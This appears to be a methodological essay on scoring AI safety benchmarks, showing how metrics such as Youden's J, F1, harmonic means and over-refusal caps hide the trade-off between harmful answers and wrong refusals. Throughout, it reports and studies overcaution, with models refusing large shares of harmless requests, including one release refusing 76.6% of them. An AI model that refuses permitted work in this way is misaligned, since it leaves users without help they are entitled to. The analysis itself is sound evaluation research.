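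Two medical papers seem to disagree about this assumption. *New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty* follows the biostatistician Margaret Pepe in recommending *J* when the two errors have similar costs. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) argues that the cost ratio implied by *J* changes with prevalence, and doubts that it matches what decision makers want. The two papers agree if half of the patients are ill. When a disease is rare, weighting the two error *rates* equally gives each missed case far more weight than each false alarm, so Smits's account is the one to use for refusals.

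There is no good reason to count a harmful answer as worse, relative to a wrong refusal, just because harmful requests are rarer. Suppose a company moves a chatbot from a service where 1% of requests are harmful to one where 0.1% are. If it keeps ranking settings by *J*, it will unintentionally treat each harmful answer as equivalent to ten times as many wrong refusals as before.

A recent benchmark shows how much a single *J* can conceal. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested 19 models on protein design. They wrote 47 sets of three matched prompts, which differ in whether the target protein is harmless, borderline or "dual-use", meaning that it comes from a dangerous organism or is a toxin. They added 15 prompts that ask openly for harmful work, which any well-aligned model should refuse. Two models come out almost level when *J* is calculated from the openly harmful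 prompts and the harmless ones:

| Model | Openly harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 33.3% | 0.667 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 72.0% | 6.0% | 0.660 |

A biologist doing routine work would find these models very different. If 1% of requests were harmful, choosing Opus would mean refusing about 97 more harmless requests for each additional harmful request refused. If 0.1% were harmful, it would mean refusing about 970 more. Someone worried about engineered toxins might accept either figure, but even 97 might be too many for a laboratory whose automated work stops at every refusal.

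### Means and harmonic means of safety and helpfulness

Some papers average a safety rate and a helpfulness rate. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025), for example, takes the plain mean of the share of harmless responses to harmful prompts and the share of helpful responses to ordinary ones. If every answer to an ordinary prompt were helpful, this would be balanced accuracy, with the same exchange rate between the two errors. But an unhelpful answer lowers the score as much as a refusal does, so the mean also reflects how well the model writes.

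The harmonic mean has become a popular alternative. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) defends it on the grounds that a plain mean lets a high value on one side make up for a low value on the other. A model that refuses everything has a safety rate of 1 and a helpfulness rate of 0. Its plain mean is 0.5, which might seem mediocre, but its harmonic mean is 0.

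That protection makes the exchange rate depend on the model. Near a given operating point, raising *S* by one percentage point changes the score as much as raising *U* by (*U* / *S*)² points. If 1% of prompts are harmful, one harmful answer counts as much as 199 wrong refusals for DeepSeek-R1-7B, which is weaker on safety. For Airavata-7B, which refuses two in five harmless prompts, one harmful answer counts as much as 45 wrong refusals.

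Helping a fraudster does the same damage whichever model does it, so the number of wrong refusals that counts as equal to one harmful answer probably shouldn't depend on the model. The harmonic mean favors balanced rates, though balance has no value of its own. Suppose one method scores 90% on both safety and helpfulness, and another scores 100% on safety and 80% on helpfulness. The first has the higher harmonic mean (0.900 against 0.889) whatever share of requests is harmful. But if that share is 1%, anyone who would accept more than 99 extra wrong refusals to prevent one harmful answer should choose the second.

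### F1 and the number of harmless prompts

F1 is usually the harmonic mean of two other quantities. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, and precision is the share of its refusals that are right. In counts,

F1 = 2 × right refusals / (right refusals + wrong refusals + harmful prompts)

The F1 formula includes the number of wrong refusals but not the number of correct answers to harmless prompts, so adding harmless prompts lowers F1 even if the model's behavior doesn't change.

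Suppose method A refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones, while method B refuses 85% and 1%. With 313 harmful prompts, the number of harmless prompts determines the winner:

| Harmless prompts in the test | F1 of method A | F1 of method B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.959 | 0.917 |
| 500 | 0.901 | 0.911 |

The two methods tie when the test set has about 415 harmless prompts. In use, A wrongly refuses 0.9 more harmless requests for each additional harmful request it refuses if half of requests are harmful, and 89 more if 1% are. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the users and the harm, not on the size of the test set.

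Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, used a test set of this kind, with 500 ordinary queries from the Alpaca instruction dataset and all 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT. Their method, PreSafe, trains models to decide before reasoning whether to refuse. They compared it with two earlier training methods, SafeChain and R2D. They reported both refusal rates, but added F1 because the two numbers "move in opposite directions and are not directly comparable across methods."

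Their results for DeepSeek-R1-14B show how much the choice of 500 matters:

| Method | Harmless refused | Harmful refused | F1 with 500 harmless queries | F1 with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain | 1.0% | 47.1% | 0.634 | 0.627 |
| R2D | 37.2% | 94.2% | 0.743 | 0.602 |
| PreSafe | 8.8% | 95.2% | 0.910 | 0.853 |

The last column assumes that refusal rates would stay the same in a larger sample. With 1,000 ordinary queries, SafeChain would have beaten R2D instead of losing by a wide margin.

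Chen and colleagues' main conclusion still holds, and mostly does not depend on F1. On five of the six models they tested, PreSafe refuses more harmful queries and fewer harmless ones than R2D, so it is better however the two errors are weighted. The comparison with SafeChain does depend on the weighting. On DeepSeek-R1-14B, PreSafe wrongly refuses about 16 more harmless requests than SafeChain for each additional harmful request it refuses if 1% of requests are harmful, and about 160 more if 0.1% are.

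A model that refused every query would get an F1 score of 0.556 on their test. That is higher than SafeChain's score on two of the six models, and higher than the scores of two of the original models with no safety training added, although none of those four refuses more than 12% of ordinary queries. A model that refused nothing would score zero, so F1 is much harsher on never refusing than on always refusing.

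Using a realistic share of harmful prompts would not fix F1. Within any test set, F1 counts one harmful answer as 2/F1 − 1 wrong refusals, which is 1 for a perfect method, 1.2 at an F1 of 0.9 and 3 at an F1 of 0.5. A harmful answer thus counts as little more than a wrong refusal unless the method is very poor. When 1% of prompts are harmful, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B have practically the same F1, about 0.72, even though DeepSeek gives many harmful answers.

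OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool*, which tests safety filters on a developer's own labeled examples, reports precision, recall and F1 as standard, so developers can easily report F1 without considering what it assumes about the two errors. Two developers who tested the same filter on different mixes of examples could get quite different F1 scores.

### Caps on over-refusal

A researcher can avoid combining the two errors by setting a maximum over-refusal rate and then picking, from the methods or settings that stay under it, the one that refuses the most harmful requests. A method that refuses everything would exceed the maximum, so it could not be picked. This approach suits a business that knows how many refusals its customers will tolerate.

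Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, used the 10% cap mentioned earlier to decide how strongly to edit each model. They relaxed it to 15% for health and legal prompts, which they call gray areas. Their results for Gemma-3-4B include operating points above and below 10%. The comparison method edits the same type of weights without first locating the ones most involved in refusing.

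| Category and method | Harmless refused | Harmful refused |
|---|---|---|
| Legal, C-Δθ | 11.2% | 36.8% |
| Legal, comparison method | 6.4% | 34.0% |
| Health, C-Δθ | 9.6% | 52.2% |
| Health, comparison method | 12.4% | 52.4% |

Under a 10% cap on wrong refusals, the comparison method wins on legal prompts and C-Δθ wins on health prompts. Under a 15% cap, both results reverse. An exchange rate, meaning the number of extra wrong refusals someone would accept to refuse one more harmful request, gives steadier answers. If 1% of requests are harmful, C-Δθ, the stricter method on legal prompts, makes about 170 more wrong refusals there for each additional harmful request it refuses. On health prompts the comparison method is stricter, and the figure is nearly 1,400. Someone with an exchange rate of 500 would therefore choose C-Δθ for both, a result that neither cap gives.

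Relaxing the cap for health and legal prompts is also odd because it accepts more wrong refusals to prevent less serious harm. The harmful prompts in these categories include requests for medical or legal advice that should come from a professional, and most people would consider answering those less serious than helping with a crime.

A model passes a cap on wrong refusals if it stays under the limit, whatever its refusals achieve. Editing Gemma-3-4B for health prompts raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 0.4% to 9.6% and of harmful ones from 4.6% to 52.2%, so the edited model passes a 10% cap. If only one request in a thousand were harmful, it would wrongly refuse about 193 more requests for each additional harmful request it refused. A developer with a 10% threshold would be much better off with the original model.

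A cap on over-refusal treats any number of wrong refusals as acceptable to prevent one harmful answer below the cap, and none as acceptable above it. At the cap, the number accepted depends on how the method responds to a stricter setting. Suppose the cap is 10%, and going from 9% to 10% over-refusal lets one method refuse two percentage points more of the harmful requests, and another only a tenth of a point more. If 1% of requests are harmful, a developer who goes up to the cap accepts about 50 more wrong refusals per harmful answer prevented with the first method and 990 with the second.

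Kasliwal and colleagues' main comparison is sounder than the cap. They tuned the methods to refuse similar shares of harmful prompts and then compared over-refusal, which leaves little trade-off between the two errors to judge. On crime prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, the comparison method refused 86.0% of harmful prompts and 15.4% of harmless ones, while C-Δθ refused 83.6% and 2.6%. At 1% prevalence, only someone with an exchange rate above about 530 would prefer the comparison method.

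Other developers set much tighter caps. Constellation Network tested a detector for prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model) and chose the cut-off with the highest F1 among those with a false alarm rate of at most 1%. If one request in a thousand is an attack, a 1% cap allows about ten false alarms per attack, compared with about a hundred under a 10% cap.

A developer who wants a cap can derive it from a threshold instead of choosing a round number. A method is worse than refusing nothing once

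over-refusal rate > (1 − harmful compliance rate) × exchange rate × prevalence / (1 − prevalence)

With an exchange rate of 9 and no harmful answers, the limit is 9.1% at 1% prevalence and 0.9% at 0.1%. A 10% cap is about right for that developer at 1% prevalence but about eleven times too high at 0.1%. Passing the derived cap shows only that a method is better than using none, so the developer still has to compare net benefit to choose among the methods that pass.

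### Combined scores on leaderboards

Public leaderboards use many of these scores. HiveTrace ranks guard models, which are classifiers that label content as safe or harmful. For each dataset, it takes the harmonic mean of the share of safe content passed and the share of harmful content caught. A guard that misses 10% of harmful content and blocks 30% of safe content scores 0.79, as does one that misses 30% of harmful content and blocks 10% of safe content. If 1% of content is harmful, the first guard blocks 99 more safe items than the second for each additional harmful item it catches, so most people would clearly prefer one to the other.

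HiveTrace then takes a harmonic mean across the datasets on each topic, so that high scores on easy datasets cannot hide a poor result. A dataset on which a guard scores 0.5 gets over three times the weight of one on which it scores 0.9. Giving low scores more weight makes sense for missed attacks, since attackers look for the weakest point, but less sense for false alarms, because ordinary users do not seek out the requests that a guard handles worst.

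The RefusalBench leaderboard has a different problem because *J* depends on what counts as harmful. Weidener and colleagues' paper mainly counts the dual-use prompts as harmful, which ask about dangerous proteins but keep a legitimate research context. Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* leaderboard uses the 15 openly harmful prompts instead, although it describes its *J* as the paper's headline metric. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a *J* of 0.13 by the first definition and 0.92 by the second, while GPT-5.4 Mini's falls from 0.38 to 0.06. Weidener and colleagues report both versions and warn that a single *J* is "underspecified" unless its definition is given.

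Scale AI reports the two errors separately on its FORTRESS leaderboard, which covers risks to national security and public safety. The leaderboard ranks models by a risk score for harmful content and shows an over-refusal score in parentheses. Over-refusal has no effect on the ranking, so a model that refused everything would come first. Scale Labs notes that every adversarial prompt has a harmless counterpart, so the data for a ranking that counts both errors already exist.

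*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* argues that recall is the critical metric for safety because missing harmful content is riskier than a false alarm. That may well be true in most cases when one miss is compared with one false alarm. But ranking guards by recall assumes that a miss is worse than any number of false alarms, and a guard that blocked everything would have perfect recall.

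Scores that merge more than two measures can be even harder to interpret. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, combines four measures into its overall score. One is the average severity of a model's harmful responses, on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose a model gives nine harmful responses with a severity of 2 and one with a severity of 10, for an average of 2.8. If its developer fixes the nine mild cases, the average rises to 10, even though the model is safer. The benchmark's separate measure of how often the model responds harmfully would improve.

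Even the safety half of a combined score may not measure a single ability. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) analyzed the results of 81 models on HELM Safety, a widely used set of safety tests. On three of the four relevant datasets, the models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. On the fourth, HarmBench, a single underlying ability to refuse harmful requests could not explain the pattern of responses. Two models with the same HarmBench average may fail on different kinds of request, so their harmful answers may not be equally serious.

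### When one number is enough

Chen and colleagues' complaint about reporting two numbers is fair. RefusalBench's leaderboard lists 22 models, which makes 231 pairs, and no reader will weigh the two errors separately for each pair. A developer who tests hundreds of settings automatically also needs a rule for choosing one.

A single score is least risky for tracking one system on a fixed test. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Weidener and colleagues' *J* fell from 0.667 to 0.234. Both versions refused every dual-use prompt, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 33.3% to 76.6%. The new version was therefore worse on this test however the two errors are weighted, and any score that counts wrong refusals would have shown the decline. A steady score is less informative, because *J* stays the same when over-refusal rises by five points and harmful compliance falls by five. Automatic alarms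 should therefore track each error rate as well.

Tracking also requires the test to stay the same. Opus 4.8 later got a *J* of 0.43 on the leaderboard, but two of the three judges had changed by then, and Applied Scientific Intelligence advises caution in comparing results across the two panels. Mozilla.ai builds this condition into its software for testing guardrails. According to its *Benchmarks & Model Cards* page, two scores are comparable only if they come from the same revision of a dataset, among other conditions. That rule is essential for accuracy and F1, since both change with the mix of prompts.

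For comparisons between systems, a single score is acceptable when it states its weight. Dividing net benefit by prevalence gives a convenient version with a maximum of 1:

score = 1 − harmful compliance rate − over-refusal rate × (1 − prevalence) / (prevalence × exchange rate)

At 1% prevalence and an exchange rate of 99, this is *J*. At an exchange rate of 19, each point of over-refusal counts 5.2 times as much as a point of harmful compliance. Treating every openly harmful prompt that a model did not refuse as a harmful answer, the change reverses two of the leading models in Weidener and colleagues' results:

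| Model | Openly harmful refused | Harmless refused | Score at an exchange rate of 99 | Score at an exchange rate of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 3.0% | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 89.3% | 0.4% | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The order changes at an exchange rate of about 24. A leaderboard for biological research could reasonably state a much higher rate and put Grok first. If only 0.1% of requests were harmful, the order would change at about 240, and the case for Grok would be less obvious. If the leaderboard also publishes the two error rates, readers who disagree with its exchange rate or prevalence can recalculate the ranking.

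## What Pareto plots show and leave out

Researchers who do not want to choose an exchange rate between over-refusal and harmful compliance often plot the two rates on separate axes instead of combining them, with one point for each method. One method dominates another when it is at least as good on both rates and better on at least one. The methods that no other method in the comparison dominates form the Pareto frontier, which a Pareto plot marks. Al Hasan and Biswas draw a Pareto plot for OR-Bench and mark the models on the frontier with stars.

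Among the five models in the running example, Qwen-2.5-7B dominates Llama-3-8B and Airavata-7B, so the frontier consists of Falcon3-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and DeepSeek-R1-7B.

### What dominance settles

Choosing between Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B requires neither a threshold nor an estimate of prevalence, and the other benchmarks in the audit support the same choice. Qwen refuses fewer prompts than Llama on XSTest, ToxiGen and BOLD, and its harmful compliance rate is never higher.

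A model that dominates another on one benchmark does not always dominate it on a second. Falcon3-7B also dominates Llama-3-8B on OR-Bench. On XSTest, however, Llama-3-8B dominates Falcon3-7B, because neither model gives a harmful answer and Falcon refuses about twice as often (8.89% against 4.22%). XSTest is small, so chance may explain part of the reversal, but a developer whose users send prompts like those in both benchmarks could not rule out either model.

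The frontier also depends on which methods the researcher includes. In the full results, only Qwen-2.5-32B and Mistral-7B are on it, and between them they dominate the other 20 models. Among models with up to 9 billion parameters, the frontier is Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Being on the frontier is therefore weak evidence for a new method, since leaving out one strong competitor may be enough to put it there.

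### What the plot omits

The plot doesn't rank the models on the Pareto frontier. Ranking them requires knowing what share of requests are harmful and how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one harmful answer. For example, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B are both on the frontier, but nearly everyone should prefer Qwen if 1% of requests are harmful.

Choosing the point nearest the corner where both errors are zero, on axes with equal scales, treats one percentage point of over-refusal as equal to one point of harmful compliance. The relative weight this gives to a single error of each kind therefore depends on the prevalence of harmful requests, as it does with the Youden index. Stretching one axis or switching to a logarithmic scale can change which point looks nearest.

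Pareto plots also usually omit default strategies, such as refusing nothing, and adding them would not help much if dominance were the only test. Refusing nothing gives an over-refusal rate of zero, so a method can dominate it only by never refusing a harmless request, and almost every real method refuses a few. A method could therefore do far more damage than good and still be on the frontier alongside using no method at all.

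Most plots also show points without error bars. Qwen-2.5-7B gave about one harmful answer to OR-Bench's 655 harmful prompts, Llama-3-8B gave about two, and Falcon gave none. If Falcon had given one harmful answer, it would have matched Qwen on harm while over-refusing far more, and it would no longer have been on the five-model frontier.

### A moderator that is never the best choice

A method can be on the frontier and still not be the best choice for anyone. The results of *Safety-Flag*, Yibo Hu's benchmark of content moderators, include an example. Hu took 198 to 200 items from each of seven safety datasets. The items, about half of them harmful, include prompts, statements about social groups and descriptions of immoral acts. Six general-purpose language models decided whether to flag each item. Hu also tested four dedicated guard models and three reference models.

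| Moderator | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |

Gemma-2-9B dominates Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which leaves four of the six models on the frontier. Hu then mapped which of the six has the lowest expected loss, given the prevalence of harmful content and the exchange rate, the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss.

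| Cost of a miss | 1% harmful | 5% harmful | 10% harmful | 25% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OLMo | OLMo | OLMo | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| 5 | OLMo | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| 10 | OLMo | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Gemma |

The map leaves out the option of flagging nothing, which raises no false alarms but misses all harmful content. Without that option, OLMo looks like the moderator to use when harmful content is rare. Readers can add the option using the published error rates.

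Of two moderators, the one with fewer false alarms is cheaper when

exchange rate × prevalence / (1 − prevalence) < difference in false-alarm rates / difference in miss rates

For OLMo and Qwen2.5-32B, the right-hand side is (0.186 − 0.098) / (0.541 − 0.087), or 0.194. For flagging nothing and OLMo, it is 0.098 / (1 − 0.541), or 0.213. OLMo is therefore better than Qwen only when the left-hand side is below 0.194. But flagging nothing is better than OLMo whenever the left-hand side is below 0.213, so OLMo is never the best of the three options.

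Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are harmful and a miss counts as 10 false alarms. Flagging nothing then amounts to 1,000 false alarms. Using OLMo, the best moderator on the map for this case, amounts to about 1,511, and using Qwen2.5-32B to about 1,928. At this prevalence, Qwen is worth using only if a miss counts as more than about 20 false alarms, which is above the highest value on the map.

Flagging nothing has a lower cost than OLMo in all five cells where OLMo had the lowest cost of any model. Flagging everything has a slightly lower cost than Gemma in Gemma's only such cell, at 0.500 per item against 0.511. Qwen2.5-32B still has the lowest cost in its nine cells, but Hu treats its results as indicative only because its runs mixed numerical precisions. Even if Qwen2.5-32B were left out, OLMo would not have the lowest cost in any cell when compared with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and flagging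 nothing.

The difference between 0.194 and 0.213 is small. With about 700 harmless items, OLMo's true false-alarm rate could easily be two percentage points lower, and it would then beat the other methods in a narrow band of conditions. Flagging nothing would still do better than OLMo in all five of those cells.

A more serious problem is that these false-alarm rates may not apply to ordinary content. Some of the harmless items come from XSTest, a test set written to provoke mistakes. If every moderator's false-alarm rate were a tenth as high in practice, moderation would be worthwhile far more often than calculated here. But OLMo would still never be the cheapest, because all the crossing points would fall by the same factor.

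OLMo is on the frontier only because the map is limited to six entrants. It leaves out two of Hu's reference models, gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-5.4-mini, which both dominate OLMo. If the map included them and the default strategies, gpt-4.1-mini would have the lowest loss in six of the 15 cells, Qwen2.5-32B in five, flagging nothing in three and flagging everything in one.

### The convex hull and cost curves

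The approach in Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* is a quick way to find methods like OLMo in a larger comparison. It starts from a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) plot. For refusals, the plot has the over-refusal rate on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful requests that the method stops on the vertical axis. A method that refuses nothing is at the bottom left corner, one that refuses everything is at the top right, and a perfect method would be at the top left.

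Imagine pinning a string to the two default corners and pulling it tight over the points from the upper left. The line it makes is the upper edge of the convex hull. Provost and Fawcett prove that a method has the lowest expected cost under some combination of costs and prevalence only if it is on this edge. The reason is that operating points with equal expected cost lie on a straight line, with slope

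(1 − prevalence) / (prevalence × exchange rate)

Such a line, moved in from the upper left, always touches the string before it reaches any point below the string. A steep line, which means rare harm or a low exchange rate, touches it near the end where the model refuses nothing, while a shallow line touches it near the end where the model refuses everything.

The hull is also useful to people who can give only a range for their exchange rate. In an example from Provost and Fawcett, harmless cases outnumber harmful ones five to one, a false alarm costs $10 to $20, and a miss costs $200 to $250. These figures give slopes from 0.2 to 0.5, and one of their classifiers is best across that whole range. Over a wider range of slopes, three classifiers are each best for part of the range.

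A company can reach any point on the line between two methods by choosing between them at random for each item. For example, in the *Safety-Flag* results, it could send a random 53% of items to Qwen2.5-32B and flag none of the rest. It would then flag 9.8% of harmless items, the same share as OLMo, and catch 48.1% of harmful ones, compared with OLMo's 45.9%.

Few companies would want to run a moderator this way, because a user could resend a refused request until it was accepted. The mixture is therefore more useful for judging other moderators than for deployment. A method below the string can still be useful to a company that will not randomize. If such a company has a firm limit of 10% on false alarms, OLMo is the only one of the six moderators that qualifies.

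In the OR-Bench results of Cui and colleagues, 11 of the 32 models are undominated on the hard harmless prompts and the harmful prompts, but the same test removes six of them. The five on the hull are Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Llama-2-7b and Claude-2.1. Claude-3.5-Sonnet, one of the six removed, refused 43.8% of the hard harmless prompts and accepted 3.0% of the harmful ones. Sending about one request in six to Llama-2-7b and the rest to GPT-4-turbo would give the same acceptance rate on harmful prompts, but a refusal rate of only about 25% on the hard harmless ones.

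That result is uncertain. Claude-3.5-Sonnet would have been on the hull if it had refused about five more harmful prompts, and GPT-4-turbo was one of the models used to decide which prompts counted as harmless, which may have biased the results in its favor. All of these models are also old. But the exercise shows how much a frontier can shrink when it is limited to models that could be the best choice for somebody.

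Cost curves, which the computer scientists Chris Drummond and Robert Holte developed, present the same information in a form that is easier to read. They combine prevalence and the exchange rate into one number between 0 and 1:

*x* = prevalence × exchange rate / (prevalence × exchange rate + 1 − prevalence)

The expected cost of a method, scaled so that getting everything wrong costs 1, is then

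cost = *x* × miss rate + (1 − *x*) × false-alarm rate

Each method is drawn as a straight line that starts at its false-alarm rate on the left and ends at its miss rate on the right. The line for flagging nothing rises from 0 to 1, and the line for flagging everything falls from 1 to 0. At each value of *x*, the method with the lowest line is the best choice, and the methods that are lowest somewhere are on the hull. For the six moderators, flagging nothing is lowest until *x* reaches about 17%, Qwen2.5-32B is lowest from there to 88%, Gemma-2-9B from 88% to 91%, and flagging everything after that. OLMo's line is never the lowest.

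A cost curve covers every prevalence in one plot, whereas a decision curve needs a separate plot for each. But hardly anyone knows their own *x*. For example, someone who expects 1% of requests to be harmful and has an exchange rate of 10 would have to calculate that their *x* is 9%. Decision curves seem better for presenting results to people who have thought about a threshold, and cost curves for checking quickly whether a method is ever worth using.

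### Better methods and stricter settings

Two points on a Pareto plot may differ because one method is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or only because it is stricter. A developer can usually copy a stricter setting by changing a system prompt or a cut-off, while better separation is a real advance. Four of the models that Cui and colleagues tested show both kinds of difference:

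| Model | Hard harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts accepted | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 | 57.4% | 5.3% | 1.43 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | 38.4% | 7.9% | 1.71 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 | 12.7% | 37.9% | 1.45 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.7% | 3.5% | 2.95 |

GPT-4-turbo and the last GPT-3.5 release refuse the same share of hard harmless prompts, but the GPT-3.5 release accepts over ten times as many harmful ones, a gap that strictness cannot explain. The three GPT-3.5 releases differ mostly in strictness, since each refuses fewer prompts of both kinds than the one before.

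The last column gives *d*′, a measure of how well the model separates harmful from harmless requests. Like the criterion *c* described earlier, it comes from signal detection theory. It equals *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* and *F* are the shares of harmful and harmless requests that the model refuses. If the model scores both groups on one scale, and the scores follow normal curves of equal width, *d*′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and moving the cut-off does not change it. Real models may not work this way, so *d*′ is best treated as a rough check.

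Changes in *d*′ suggest how a system prompt affects refusals. Cui and colleagues' safety prompt left *d*′ at about 1.4 for GPT-3.5-turbo-0125, so it seems only to have made that model stricter. For Mistral-large, *d*′ rose from 1.9 to 2.3, so the prompt apparently also improved how well the model separates harmful from harmless requests.

Cui and colleagues tested several published defenses against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training) on two models. Most of the defenses increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts alike. The one that put example refusals before the user's request produced the most refusals of both kinds. When researchers report such a defense, only a comparison at the same over-refusal rate can show whether it does more than a sternly worded system prompt would.

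### ROC curves and matched comparisons

When a method gives each request a score, researchers can separate strictness from quality by testing every cut-off. Each cut-off gives one operating point, and joining the points gives the method's ROC curve. Comparing two methods' curves at the same over-refusal rate shows which method stops more harmful requests. If one method's curve is higher everywhere, that method is better, regardless of either method's default strictness.

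Curves often cross, and which method looks better then depends on the level chosen for the comparison. For example, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning's Razor*, trained Llama-3-8B to classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, and tested it on nine sets of examples, with and without written reasoning before the verdict. At the default cut-off, the version with reasoning was more accurate (80.6% against 76.9%). When they allowed only 1% of safe items to be flagged, it caught 13.8% of unsafe items, while the version without reasoning caught 40.0%.

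This happened because reasoning pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, including those for items the model got wrong. The model first gave one safe request, for a short video script about making money with AI tools, a 9% probability of being unsafe, and 99% by the end of its reasoning. When the model is as confident in its wrong verdicts as in its right ones, no cut-off can remove the wrong ones without losing most of the right ones too. On XSTest, the version with reasoning caught 97.4% of unsafe items at the default cut-off but none at a 1% false-alarm rate.

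Whether this counts against reasoning depends on how many false alarms a developer will accept to catch one more unsafe item. At its default cut-off, the reasoning version flagged 15.3% of safe items and caught 76.9% of unsafe ones. If 1% of items are unsafe, switching to it from the version without reasoning, when that version is set to a 1% false-alarm rate, adds about 38 false alarms for each extra unsafe item caught. That trade is worth making at a threshold of 1% but not at 10%. The calculation is approximate because Chegini and colleagues averaged results across sets of examples, each with its own cut-off, while a filter in use would probably have just one.

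Default cut-offs can also make filters look worse than they would at another setting. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested safety filters in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For two filters trained for the task, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, F1 was highest at a cut-off near 0.1 and fell as the cut-off rose, so both scored below their best at the usual 0.5. F1 is a poor guide to where the cut-off should be, but the finding shows that a ranking at 0.5 reflects the choice of cut-off as much as the filters themselves.

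Changing the cut-off barely affected Gemma-3 27B, a general-purpose model doing the same job, and it flagged too much at every setting. Such a model produces scores but offers little choice of operating point. A single point on a Pareto plot therefore describes it fairly well, but would describe LlamaGuard poorly.

A developer would not necessarily run two methods at the same over-refusal rate. Each method's best setting is the point where its curve has the slope given by the exchange rate and prevalence. A method that separates requests well may reach that slope at 0.5% over-refusal, and a weaker one at 3%. Comparing methods at the same over-refusal rate is good for judging whether a method is an advance, but comparing each at its own best setting is more useful for choosing what to deploy.

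### Methods without a cut-off

Many safety methods produce refusals and answers but no score, so they have no cut-off to move. Researchers can still obtain several operating points by varying how strict the method is. They can test a few wordings of a system prompt, from permissive to strict, repeat the test at several steering strengths, or train several copies of the model on data with different shares of refusals and harmless borderline requests.

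Training several copies of a model at different settings takes a lot of compute, but three or four points are much more informative than one. They let readers see whether the method offers a better trade-off than the alternatives or merely sits further along the same line. Researchers should test the baseline at the same number of settings, since comparing the best of five settings of a new method with one setting of an old one is unfair.

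Steering needs an extra check on answer quality, because at high strengths a model can start to give poor or garbled answers. A judge that looks only for refusals and harm would count such answers to harmless prompts as successes, so the curve would overstate the model's performance.

If a method has only one setting, the rest of its curve can be filled in by using it on a random share of items and flagging all or none of the others. In *Safety-Flag*, Llama-3.1-8B flags 84.8% of harmless items and misses 7.7% of harmful ones. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model derived from it, flags 16.5% and misses 20.8%. Neither model has the lower rate on both measures, but the original is worse as well as stricter. Using the reasoning model on a random 37% of items and flagging all the others would also miss 7.7% of harmful items, but would flag only 69% of harmless ones. This comparison requires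 no assumption about how either model scores items.

A single operating point can also be less stable than it appears. Hu tested four models on three datasets, swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in the instructions while keeping the content and policy the same. The model's main type of error reversed in four of the 12 combinations, all of them with Gemma-2-9B or OLMo-2-7B. A developer who copied a published setting with slightly different instructions might therefore end up at a different point on the plot.

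### Whether models share one trade-off curve

Cui and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 and Al Hasan and Biswas report −0.03, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Cui and colleagues correlate refusals of harmful prompts with refusals of harmless ones. Counting misses (harmful prompts the model doesn't refuse) instead of refusals changes their figure to −0.89. The two papers therefore disagree about whether there is a very strong trade-off or none.

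The different definitions of a miss explain part of the gap, and so does Airavata, as described earlier. The type of coefficient also matters. Cui and colleagues correlate the models' ranks, which limits the influence of one extreme model, while the audit correlates the rates themselves. The rank correlation for the audit's published OR-Bench rates is about −0.32 across all 22 models, including Airavata.

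The trade-off between over-refusals and misses does not seem to depend on the hard prompts that Cui and colleagues used. They also published over-refusal rates on the full set of about 80,000 prompts for 20 of the models they tested, and the rank correlation between those rates and the miss rates is about −0.88.

The choice of models probably matters a great deal. Five models appear in both studies: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9b and Qwen-1.5-7B. Among these, the rank correlation is −0.9 in Cui and colleagues' results and about −0.67 in the audit's, so both studies show a trade-off for the same models, though five is a very small sample. The trade-off fades when the audit's other 17 models are included. Several of those, such as Jais-7B and Teuken-7B, have fairly high rates of both errors, while the two larger Qwen models make almost no errors of either kind.

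The audit's coefficient is also imprecise. With 21 models, the 95% confidence interval around −0.03 runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so the result is consistent with a moderate trade-off. Cui and colleagues' coefficient is harder to attribute to chance, although many of their 32 models are versions of one another and so are not independent evidence.

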